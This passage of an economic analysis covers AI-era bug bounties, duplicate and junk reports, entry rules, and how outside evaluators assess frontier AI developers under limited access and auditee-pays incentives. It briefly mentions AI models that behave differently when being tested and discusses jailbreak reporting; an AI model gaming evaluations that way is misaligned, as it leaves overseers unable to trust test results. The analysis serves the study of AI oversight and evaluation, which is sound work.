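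Sridhar and Ng's estimate for HackerOne is close to Google's elasticity of 0.21 for all flaws. The results appear to conflict when HackerOne's figure for all flaws is compared with Google's figure for its most valuable ones. Sridhar and Ng say their estimate is probably too low because they had no measure of severity. If one programme pays $100 each for 20 easy flaws and another pays $10,000 for a single hard one, higher pay looks harmful when judged by the number of reports, although the second programme may have bought something far more useful.

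HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners hardly respond to pay and the best hackers respond more, which fits Google's experience. The two companies' reward amounts also differed greatly. The median reward in the HackerOne data was $367, and changing a reward of that size may not affect where a professional works.

The top 7% of HackerOne's hackers submit nearly 40% of valid reports, so attracting a few more hackers like them can matter more than attracting hundreds of beginners. A sponsor that judged a reward increase by the number of reports could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had wasted its money.

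### The race to report first

Because a bounty normally pays only for the first valid report, competition lowers what each researcher can expect to earn. Suppose a flaw carries a $10,000 reward and anyone who looks for it has a 20% chance of finding it. A researcher working alone can expect to earn $2,000. If ten people search independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw rises to 89%, but each can expect to earn only $893.

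The result is much worse if all ten researchers use the same AI tool and succeed or fail together. The chance that anyone finds the flaw is still 20%, the same as with one researcher, and each expects $200.

It used to take a long time for a second person to find the same flaw independently. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites RAND research that put the chance of this at under 1% within 90 days and about 40% within 14 years. It also cites a study that found duplicates rose disproportionately when the Covid pandemic brought more researchers onto a bounty platform.

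AI seems to have considerably shortened the time before a second person finds the same flaw. The developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the security list for Linux, the open-source operating system, went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most were now correct, but the list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. According to the Linux developer greg k-h (2026), different groups were finding the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

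The sponsor may also compete with outside researchers to find flaws. Google itself found 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws it disclosed in July 2026, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

Slow repairs make duplicate reports more likely, because a flaw stays in the software for others to find. Sridhar and Ng expected this to discourage researchers, but they found no clear link between slower fixes and fewer valid reports. Their data end in 2020, when duplicates were less of a threat than they are now.

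### The flood of worthless reports

AI also lets people produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. In March 2026, Bugcrowd's queue of unreviewed reports grew by 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributes almost all of the growth to low-quality submissions. Writing a convincing report used to require understanding the software. AI can now write one for a few cents, but checking it takes as long as before.

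This is adverse selection with the sponsor as the uninformed party. Suppose checking a report costs $100 and a genuine one is worth $1,500 more to the sponsor than the reward. If 15% of reports are genuine, the average report is worth $225 after rewards, which more than covers the cost of checking it. If the share falls to 5%, the average is only $75, and the sponsor does better to close the programme even though genuine reports are still arriving.

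Some sponsors have closed or restricted their programmes. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, announced the end of its bounty in January 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used software, stopped taking new reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme, one of the two comparison programmes in the reward study. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google had already demanded better proof in March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), but invalid reports evidently remained a problem.

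The curl project returned to HackerOne in March without offering rewards. By April, worthless reports were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), a post by curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood of worthless reports.

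Removing the money may have driven away people who submitted junk reports in the hope of being paid. But AI tools were improving at the same time, and Stenberg heard of the same trend at many other open-source projects, so we can't tell from curl's experience what ending the bounty achieved. Curl is evidence that a well-known project can get plenty of useful reports without paying for them. Stenberg still expected the volume to overload maintainers, who need time to check even correct reports and fix the flaws.

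### The new entry rules

Other programmes have stayed open but made it harder to take part. Most of the examples below come from Oyama and colleagues.

| Rule | Example | Possible cost to a skilled researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money for spam and low-effort AI reports, and refunds honest mistakes | Losing money if a reviewer misjudges the report |
| Report cap | Immunefi allows new accounts one report every 24 hours until one is paid | Delay, and a greater risk that someone else reports first |
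| Track record | Node.js blocks new researchers who have no reputation score on HackerOne | Exclusion, however good the finding |
| Working proof | GitHub requires a demonstration of each flaw | Extra work, and sometimes legal risk |
| Suspension and identity check | Bugcrowd applies both after ten invalid reports in a row | Loss of anonymity |

A rule requiring a track record could exclude the productive newcomers Google gained. They had no history in Google's programme when they joined, although they may have had one elsewhere.

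Proof can also be impossible to provide responsibly. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without payment because the company hadn't shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing this would have required an actual attack.

### A model of who leaves

Oyama and colleagues modelled how such rules affect a sponsor's costs. They built on the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), in which expert researchers and criminal attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The sponsor pays a reward and fixes the flaw if a researcher finds it first, but suffers the damage if an attacker does.

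Researchers join until the expected payoff from taking part equals the participation cost, which stands for the time, money or privacy that the rules require:

*π*(*n*) = *c*

Here *n* is the number of researchers, *π* is the expected payoff to each, and *c* is the participation cost. Researchers compete for the same rewards, so *π* falls as *n* rises. A higher *c* therefore leaves fewer researchers participating. Attackers never submit reports, so they bear none of this cost.

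The sponsor's total cost is

*C* = *D* + *B* + *βE*

where *D* is the expected damage from attacks, *B* the expected rewards, *E* the researchers' total search effort and *β* the cost of reviewing the reports that each unit of effort produces. Stricter rules reduce *E*, which saves review work, but they also let attackers win more races.

In the base case, raising the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.1750 cuts the number of experts from 25.81 to 8.79. The units are arbitrary, and Oyama and colleagues chose the increase to cause a fall of this size. The remaining experts each search about 17% harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort drops from 9.25 to 3.68.

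The additional damage, minus the saving on rewards, costs the sponsor 1.18. The saving on review is *β* × (9.25 − 3.68), or 5.57*β*. The two are equal when *β* is about 0.21, so the rules help the sponsor only when *β* is higher than that.

| Review burden (*β*) | Cost with looser rules | Cost with stricter rules | Effect of stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
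| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 | −2.17 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

A platform could fail to notice that attackers were finding more flaws first, because each remaining expert's chance of winning a race to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3% and average earnings would also improve.

More damaging attacks strengthen the case against strict rules. If the damage per attack rises from 30 to 100, the review burden at which strict rules break even rises from 0.21 to 0.85. But at 100, the stricter rules drive out every expert, so the sponsor gains from them only when reviewing reports costs more than having no bounty at all.

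### If the sponsor can change its reward

These results assume that the sponsor keeps its reward fixed when the rules change. In the base case, a sponsor that can adjust the reward never gains from the stricter rules, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying less, which also saves money.

With *β* at 0.2, such a sponsor would start with a reward of 17.34 and about 15 experts. After the rules tighten, its best reward rises to 19.67, but only 6.3 experts remain and its total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. Once *β* reaches about 0.30, the best reward attracts nobody and the bounty effectively closes. Stricter rules can still help if too many people would report even for no reward. Curl's experience suggests that this exception may matter in practice.

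Some sponsors now adjust rewards quickly. Google's main programme went more than a decade without a substantial change, but GitHub tightened its proof rules in May 2026 and cut its public rewards by at least half in July. Its reward for a critical flaw fell from $20,000–$30,000 to $10,000, according to *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb* (Krčmář, 2026). GitHub also created an invitation-only tier, which may let it keep proven researchers while paying everyone else less. In the model, when entry rules get stricter, the sponsor raises its reward to win back experts, but GitHub's public cut makes more sense if it mainly wanted fewer reports.

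The model's largest gap is that it contains no worthless reports. Every report costs the same to review, so entry rules can reduce the number of reports only by losing genuine experts. Real entry rules may do much better if they mostly stop worthless reports. The break-even point also depends on invented numbers, and it falls to between 0.03 and 0.20 when Oyama and colleagues assume that attackers win a more realistic share of races. If attackers and researchers usually look for different flaws, losing researchers does less damage than the model predicts.

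Sponsors can still use one of its results without knowing *β*. A rule has certainly paid off if

savings on review and rewards > damage per attack × fall in valid severe reports

Suppose a rule saves $200,000 a year and the sponsor receives five fewer valid reports of severe flaws. Even if attackers found and used all five, the rule would pay off as long as each attack cost less than $40,000. If attacks cost more, the rule may or may not have helped, because attackers probably won't find every flaw that researchers miss.

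### When a deposit works

A deposit works best when the people submitting junk are much more likely to lose it than honest researchers are. Someone with a finished report will submit it if

*pR* − *w* > *ℓd*

where *p* is the chance of being paid, *R* the reward, *w* the cost of writing the report, *ℓ* the chance of losing the deposit and *d* its size.

Suppose the reward is $2,000. A person submitting AI-written guesses spends $1 on each report and has a 1% chance of payment and a 90% chance of losing the deposit. Each report earns them $19 on average before subtracting lost deposits, so any deposit above about $21 makes reporting unprofitable. A $22 deposit would barely affect an expert with a 60% chance of payment and a 2% chance of losing the deposit, because it would cost them an average of 44 cents per report.

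The result changes for an expert whose flaw is hard to reproduce. Suppose reviewers pay for only 10% of such reports and mistake half of them for spam, and documenting the flaw takes $190 of time. The expert expects to gain $10 before accounting for the deposit, and won't report the flaw if the deposit exceeds $20. A deposit large enough to stop the guesser would stop this expert too.

Higher rewards require larger deposits. With a $50,000 reward, a 1% chance of payment is worth $500, so the sponsor would need a deposit of about $555 to deter the same guesser. Some capable researchers couldn't afford to risk that much, even if they expected to get it back. Combining a high reward with a high deposit may therefore attract well-funded professionals but lose students.

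Caps on submissions don't put the researcher's money at risk, and they barely affect anyone who submits one careful report a month. They mainly hurt people who rely on submitting many reports. If each guess has a 1% chance of earning $2,000, 50 guesses a day are worth $1,000 on average, while one is worth $20. But people can get around a cap by opening more accounts, so it needs some check on identity. Bugcrowd later introduced mandatory identity checks along with limits on submissions. Identity checks would discourage researchers who stay anonymous because they fear legal action.

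A filter that removed only worthless reports would be better than any of these rules. Bugcrowd uses AI to sort reports and spot duplicates, but advises against rejecting everything written with AI, because some of the best researchers use AI. Filters also make mistakes, and a researcher who expects to be wrongly rejected has less reason to look for flaws.

### What carries over to AI safety flaws

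Top security researchers would probably respond to higher pay for AI safety work as they do for security work, because many of them could do either. Google's results suggest that raising OpenAI's safety rewards closer to its security rewards could attract a few excellent researchers without drawing in many others. But Google ran an established programme with a known record of paying. Where researchers doubt that a developer will accept a valid report, doubling the reward may do no more to attract them than convincing them that they are twice as likely to be paid as they thought.

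Widening a programme's scope may also help. In 2025, Google added AI products to one of the comparison programmes, and they accounted for most of its additional exceptional-quality reports. These weren't necessarily safety flaws, and AI tools were spreading at the same time. Still, researchers evidently found valuable flaws once Google would pay for them. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age, and suggested that adding new software to their scope could offset this.

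Entry rules are riskier for AI safety than for software security because honest reports are harder to verify. A reviewer can usually test a software exploit by running it, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time, and people can disagree about whether its output is dangerous. An expert is therefore more likely to have a flaw that is hard to reproduce, and to give up before someone who is only guessing. Requiring proof can also force a researcher to produce the dangerous material that the safeguards exist to prevent.

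Difficult verification raises *β*, which strengthens the case for strict rules in Oyama and colleagues' model. But a missed flaw in a powerful AI system could do far more damage, which weakens that case. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger. An automatic grader, like the one in Anthropic's open challenge, makes reports easy to check, so the developer has less reason to restrict entry. This works only for flaws that the developer can describe in advance.

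Track-record rules seem particularly unsuitable, since a score based on past software flaws might well have excluded the lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's early contests. Legal protection could matter more than any of these rules. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 top HackerOne researchers in which nearly a quarter had held back a flaw because they feared liability and the company had no policy for accepting reports. Few AI vendors mention AI risks in their reporting policies, so researchers who find safety flaws may have even more reason to worry about liability.

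The value of winning the race also depends on whether the developer can fix the flaw. In the model, an attacker can't use a flaw once a researcher has reported it. But similar jailbreaks may survive a fix, so reporting a jailbreak often protects users less than reporting an ordinary software flaw. The report's main use may be to show the developer that a safeguard is too weak to rely on. A second report of the same weakness can help show this too, because it shows that the first finder wasn't uniquely skilled or lucky. A bounty that pays only the first finder gives others no reason to report the weakness again.

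## What can an outside evaluator learn when the developer controls access?

A researcher can look for flaws in a public product without permission, but only the developer can show an outsider its unreleased models, internal test results and safety records. Economic theory gives a reason to expect safe developers to open up voluntarily and to suspect those that don't, but in practice a developer that discloses nothing usually has a plausible excuse. In 2026, METR saw more inside AI companies than outside evaluators had before, but it could publish only part of the evidence behind its conclusions.

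### Who evaluates frontier models?

Government institutes, non-profits and a few companies evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

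A January 2026 estimate put the number of people doing this work at a few hundred. The number has probably grown since, because large firms such as Accenture now take part and, according to METR's *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But individual assessments still involve tiny teams. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

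Evaluators often get only "black-box" access, which means they can question a model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they also tend to get days rather than weeks. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When contracts are one-off and confidential, an evaluator offered five days can't easily find out whether another got twenty.

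A short test can miss a dangerous capability. If a model fails the same dangerous task in all 30 attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that it succeeds less than about 10% of the time. After 300 failures with no success, that limit falls to about 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the method the evaluator used. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again.

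### Why silence should give a developer away

Companies may voluntarily reveal even mediocre results, as Sanford Grossman showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose five developers have risk scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a higher score means more danger. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it by publishing an outside evaluation. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer wants outsiders to think its risk is low.

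If nobody publishes, outsiders assume every developer has the average score, 50. The developers with scores of 10 and 30 look better if they publish, so they do. The three still silent average 70, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. The last two then average 80, so the developer with 70 publishes as well. Only the most dangerous developer stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

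Economists call this unravelling. It runs in the opposite direction from Akerlof's used-car market, where the owners of the best cars leave because they can't prove their cars' quality. AI developers without credible evaluations are more like those car owners. Brundage and colleagues warn that the lack of credible evaluations produces adverse selection, since careless developers can make similar claims while spending less on safety than careful ones.

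Even with honest evaluators, unravelling requires that publishing place little burden on developers, that outsiders know when a silent developer is withholding a result, and that they can compare results across developers. AI evaluation often meets none of these three conditions.

### How a developer can stay silent and still look respectable

Publishing an evaluation can expose trade secrets and take up staff time. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that such drawbacks can stop unravelling partway. In the example, suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as a certain number of extra risk points would. If no developer is publishing at first, they behave as follows.

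| Cost of publishing | Scores of those who publish | Score that outsiders infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 90 |
| 15 points | 10, 30, 50 | 80 |
| 25 points | 10, 30 | 70 |
| 45 points | None | 50 |

When publishing costs 45 points, even the safest developer stays silent, because it would gain only 40 by publishing, and outsiders assume it is average. But if outsiders expected the safest developer to publish, they would assume that silent developers score 60 on average. The safest developer would then gain 50 points by publishing, which is more than the cost. An industry custom of publishing can therefore last once it exists, even if the same companies would never have started publishing when all of them were silent.

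In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye described another way unravelling can fail. Outsiders may not know whether a silent company has any evidence. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of holding a proven score, whatever its true risk. Those without one can't publish, so a developer may be silent because it has no score, not because it is hiding a bad one.

The developers with proven scores of 10, 30 or 50 still publish, but those with 70 or 90 don't. Developers with a true risk of 70 or 90 are always silent, while the others are silent only half the time, so outsiders give the two highest scores double weight. The average score of a silent developer is

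(10 + 30 + 50 + 2 × 70 + 2 × 90) / 7 = 58.6

The most dangerous developer therefore looks only slightly worse than average. The developer with a score of 70 would publish only if outsiders thought at least 83% of developers had a proven score.

A shortage of evaluators leaves some models untested, and so makes it easier for developers with bad results to pass as untested. Secrecy about which evaluations are under way has the same effect. Under the confidentiality rules that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. The rules protect legitimate secrets, but they also keep outsiders from knowing which developers have results.

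A public commitment to get evaluated makes this excuse less believable. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If a signatory shows no sign of an evaluation after a year, it will find it harder to claim that it never had the chance. But working with an evaluator doesn't by itself commit a company to publishing the result.

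### METR's pilot with four companies

METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose from it.

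The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some evaluation reports for a company's approval, so this was a real gain in independence.

But any company could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. As in the situation Dye described, a company that left because of a bad result would look the same as one that had never joined, so readers can't learn anything from a company's absence. Amazon, for example, is not among these four, but it is on METR's general list of companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. That listing may refer to separate work.

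The exit option could also have made the industry look safer than it was. If the five developers in the earlier example had joined and the two most dangerous had left, the average score in the report would have been 30, not 50. But companies might have refused to join a first attempt that they couldn't leave quietly, and METR offered the option partly to maintain good relations with them.

Companies could redact any private information about themselves or have METR anonymise it. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. Readers therefore know that METR considered its main conclusions intact, but they can't tell how much evidence is missing.

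Good relations with the companies also affected smaller decisions. METR challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but the reluctance to challenge redactions is more worrying because it deprives readers of evidence without their knowledge.

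METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That probably made participation more attractive, but unravelling depends on such comparisons, because a company can't gain by showing it is safer than its rivals if the report avoids ranking them. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

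### What Anthropic let METR see

METR publicly criticised a developer even though it depended on that developer's goodwill. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence. However, Anthropic's report depended heavily on private evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

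Anthropic responded by giving METR more access over the following months. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how quickly the company was improving its models and how much AI was helping. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

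METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In public, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just under a factor of two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not know how close that estimate was to two.

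This mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. An evaluator with only the public version would have found that much harder to argue.

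In the November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who want to narrow the range from the benchmarks depend heavily on METR's judgement of other evidence, much of which they can't see.

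Anthropic had the right to redact any private information in the assessment, and under that right it removed most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

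Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the commercially sensitive details could help rivals. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Better access would not have removed all the uncertainty. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had more data than anyone outside, but its own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

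In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. The table compares the terms of the three arrangements.

| | Pilot with four companies | Assessment of Anthropic's progress | Team inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | February 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Main access | Internal models and private information | Private records, data and interviews | Internal tools, offices and staff |
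| What the company may redact | Any private information about itself | Any private information | Information in categories set in advance |
| What METR may tell readers about redactions | Those it judged highly relevant | Whether there were any and whether they affected its findings | What they were like and whether it thinks they were justified |

The newest terms are the best for readers. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), lists customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how Anthropic builds its models among the protected categories. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides whether material belongs in a category (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It could therefore interpret a category too broadly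 to cover embarrassing material.

METR's right to call a redaction unjustified gives some protection against this. Readers can't tell what an unexplained gap means, but they would probably assume the worst if the evaluator had objected to it. In the theory's terms, this restores some of the pressure to disclose. The protection lasts only as long as METR is willing to criticise a company that can end its access.

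### Why developers limit access, and how they could allow more

Charnock and colleagues describe security, including the protection of trade secrets, and staff time as the two main problems for developers. Evaluators sometimes need a version of a model with its safeguards removed, which would be dangerous if it leaked. Even modest access to a model's internal workings can reveal secrets. For example, an outsider who sees the exact probability a model gives each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size. People who evaluate several companies could also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

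Attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its public systems. The key only gave access to models already public, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. Still, a developer could reasonably want to see strong security before handing over anything more valuable.

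A developer with something to hide could give the same reasons for refusing access as a developer with real concerns. Outsiders can test those reasons by offering access that addresses the objection. For example, if a developer refuses to send files because they might leak, an evaluator can offer to read them in the developer's office. A developer that rejects every safe alternative probably has another reason for refusing.

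Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access and match them to the three standards for "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
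| AL2 | Also see some internal signals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | A large improvement in capability |
| AL3 | Examine all internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A dramatic improvement, or a release that depends on the result |

Standard levels would let readers quickly see how thorough an evaluation could have been. They would also make contracts easier to compare and quicker to negotiate. But a single label can hide important differences, because the time allowed, access to the model and information about it can vary separately. In its November assessment, METR had eleven weeks and a great deal of private information but could not use the unreleased models.

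Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, which measures how confident readers can be in the conclusions. At the lowest of its four levels, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, AAL-4, they can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that existing assessments had reached AAL-1 at best. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

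METR's team inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, because it can look beyond individual models and talk to staff directly. But an evaluator who works mostly from a company's own records can miss anything the company doesn't record.

Developers can allow deeper access by using precautions from other industries. Banks and drug companies already let inspectors read documents in supervised rooms or use temporary accounts that record what they open. A developer can let evaluators run approved analyses on a model through a controlled connection without giving them a copy. Secure enclaves, which are isolated computing systems that can hide each side's data from the other, could allow more access. They currently require everyone to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools need to become more efficient for very large computations. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise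 material that is too sensitive to share directly.

Staff time is easier to save, because a developer can appoint one person to deal with evaluators, and both sides can start from a published standard instead of negotiating every term. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often invite evaluations that no law requires. But these invitations are evidence only about the companies that volunteered and the access they chose to give, and the companies with the most to lose from an evaluation are the least likely to volunteer.

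Secure access also helps evaluators more than readers. It can let METR study a secret without being able to copy it, but METR still can't publish it. In November, METR had already seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but the public couldn't see it. As evaluators see more private evidence, readers need better reasons to trust them. Who chooses and pays the evaluators is an important part of that trust.

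### Why are there so few evaluators?

Funding alone can't get an evaluator into a developer's office, and lack of money doesn't seem to be holding back METR, the best-known evaluator. Its $71 million in commitments would pay for many assessments with two and a half staff, even if each employee cost $1 million a year. Newer organisations may find it much harder to raise money, and donors may prefer to fund a group that developers already let in.

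A shortage of skill better explains why there are so few evaluators. Evaluators have to understand how a test can mislead, including when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stresses the need for expertise in the kind of system they are testing. AI agents are especially demanding to test because the software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. Solaiman noted that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that testing the whole agent is still expensive.

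Some of the missing skill results from unequal knowledge. People learn to interpret a developer's private data by working with it, and for now they can do that mainly by joining the developer or one of the few evaluators it admits. A university group might have excellent researchers but no experience with unreleased models. It also has to hire people before it knows whether any developer will give them useful access, and because contracts are confidential, it can't find out what to expect. Like the bounty researcher who can't tell which developers have flaws left to find, the group may reasonably decide not to start.

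METR's experience in 2026 comes closest to separating access from the other two explanations. METR already had capable staff and money when Anthropic opened its private records, and it then reached conclusions it could not have supported from public information. So limited access had been restricting what an existing evaluator could learn. This doesn't show that wider access would bring in new evaluators, because Anthropic chose an organisation it already knew and admitted only six people.

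A developer could better test why few outside teams take part by publishing access terms open to any qualified team. If new teams applied right away, uncertainty about access had been keeping them away. If few qualified teams applied, a shortage of skill would be the more likely cause, and the remedy would be to train people.

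## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the evaluator?

When a company chooses and pays its own evaluator (the "auditee pays" model), the evaluator has a reason to keep the company happy. The best evidence that reform can help is a field experiment on pollution auditors in India that cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. AI has no comparable experiment yet. Illinois law and an EU code of practice now call for outside evaluations of the most advanced developers, but both let the developer choose the evaluator.

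### Why evaluators soften their reports

Suppose an evaluator makes $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a critical report brings a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the evaluator $250,000 on average. Softening the report could cost the evaluator $5 million of other business if anyone found out. But if the chance of discovery is only 2%, the expected loss is $100,000, so the evaluator does better financially to soften the report. Reporting honestly is the more profitable choice only when the chance of discovery is above 5%.

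Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

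Careful evaluators may also leave the market. If clients want only a clean report, an evaluator who skips the tests can sell one for less than a careful evaluator spends on testing. The careful evaluator must then do less testing, lose money or find other work. Low quality drives out high quality, as in Akerlof's used-car market, but here the client may know which evaluators are careful, while the people who rely on the report can't tell.

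In AI, a developer can also punish an evaluator by refusing access to its models, even if donations fund the evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid damaging findings because their access to future models depends on good relations with the developer. Changing who pays would not remove this pressure unless the developer also lost some control over access.

### How choice can bias honest results

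A developer can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators measure a model's risk, and their errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. If the developer publishes only the most favourable report, the published result is biased in its favour by an average of

3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations.

For example, suppose a model's true risk score is 60, the highest acceptable score is 50, and each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. A single evaluator has a 16% chance of wrongly scoring the model below 50. The chance that at least one evaluator does so is 40% with three evaluators and 82% with ten.

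If a developer commissioned three reports and published only the best, the published results would vary less than single results do, with a standard deviation about a quarter smaller. Readers therefore couldn't detect the selection by checking whether the published results were erratic. They could correct for the average bias if they knew that the developer had commissioned three reports, and publishing all three would remove it.

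The bias is smaller when evaluators make the same mistakes, because the developer can't escape a shared error by switching evaluators. If half the variance of each error is common to all three evaluators, the bias falls to 0.60 standard deviations. But a developer may not need to buy three reports every time. If one evaluator's methods consistently produce low risk scores, the developer can learn this once and keep hiring that evaluator.

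### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they choose and pay. Auditors need a certificate that the regulator renews every two years, they can lose it for false reporting, and they can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

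Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.

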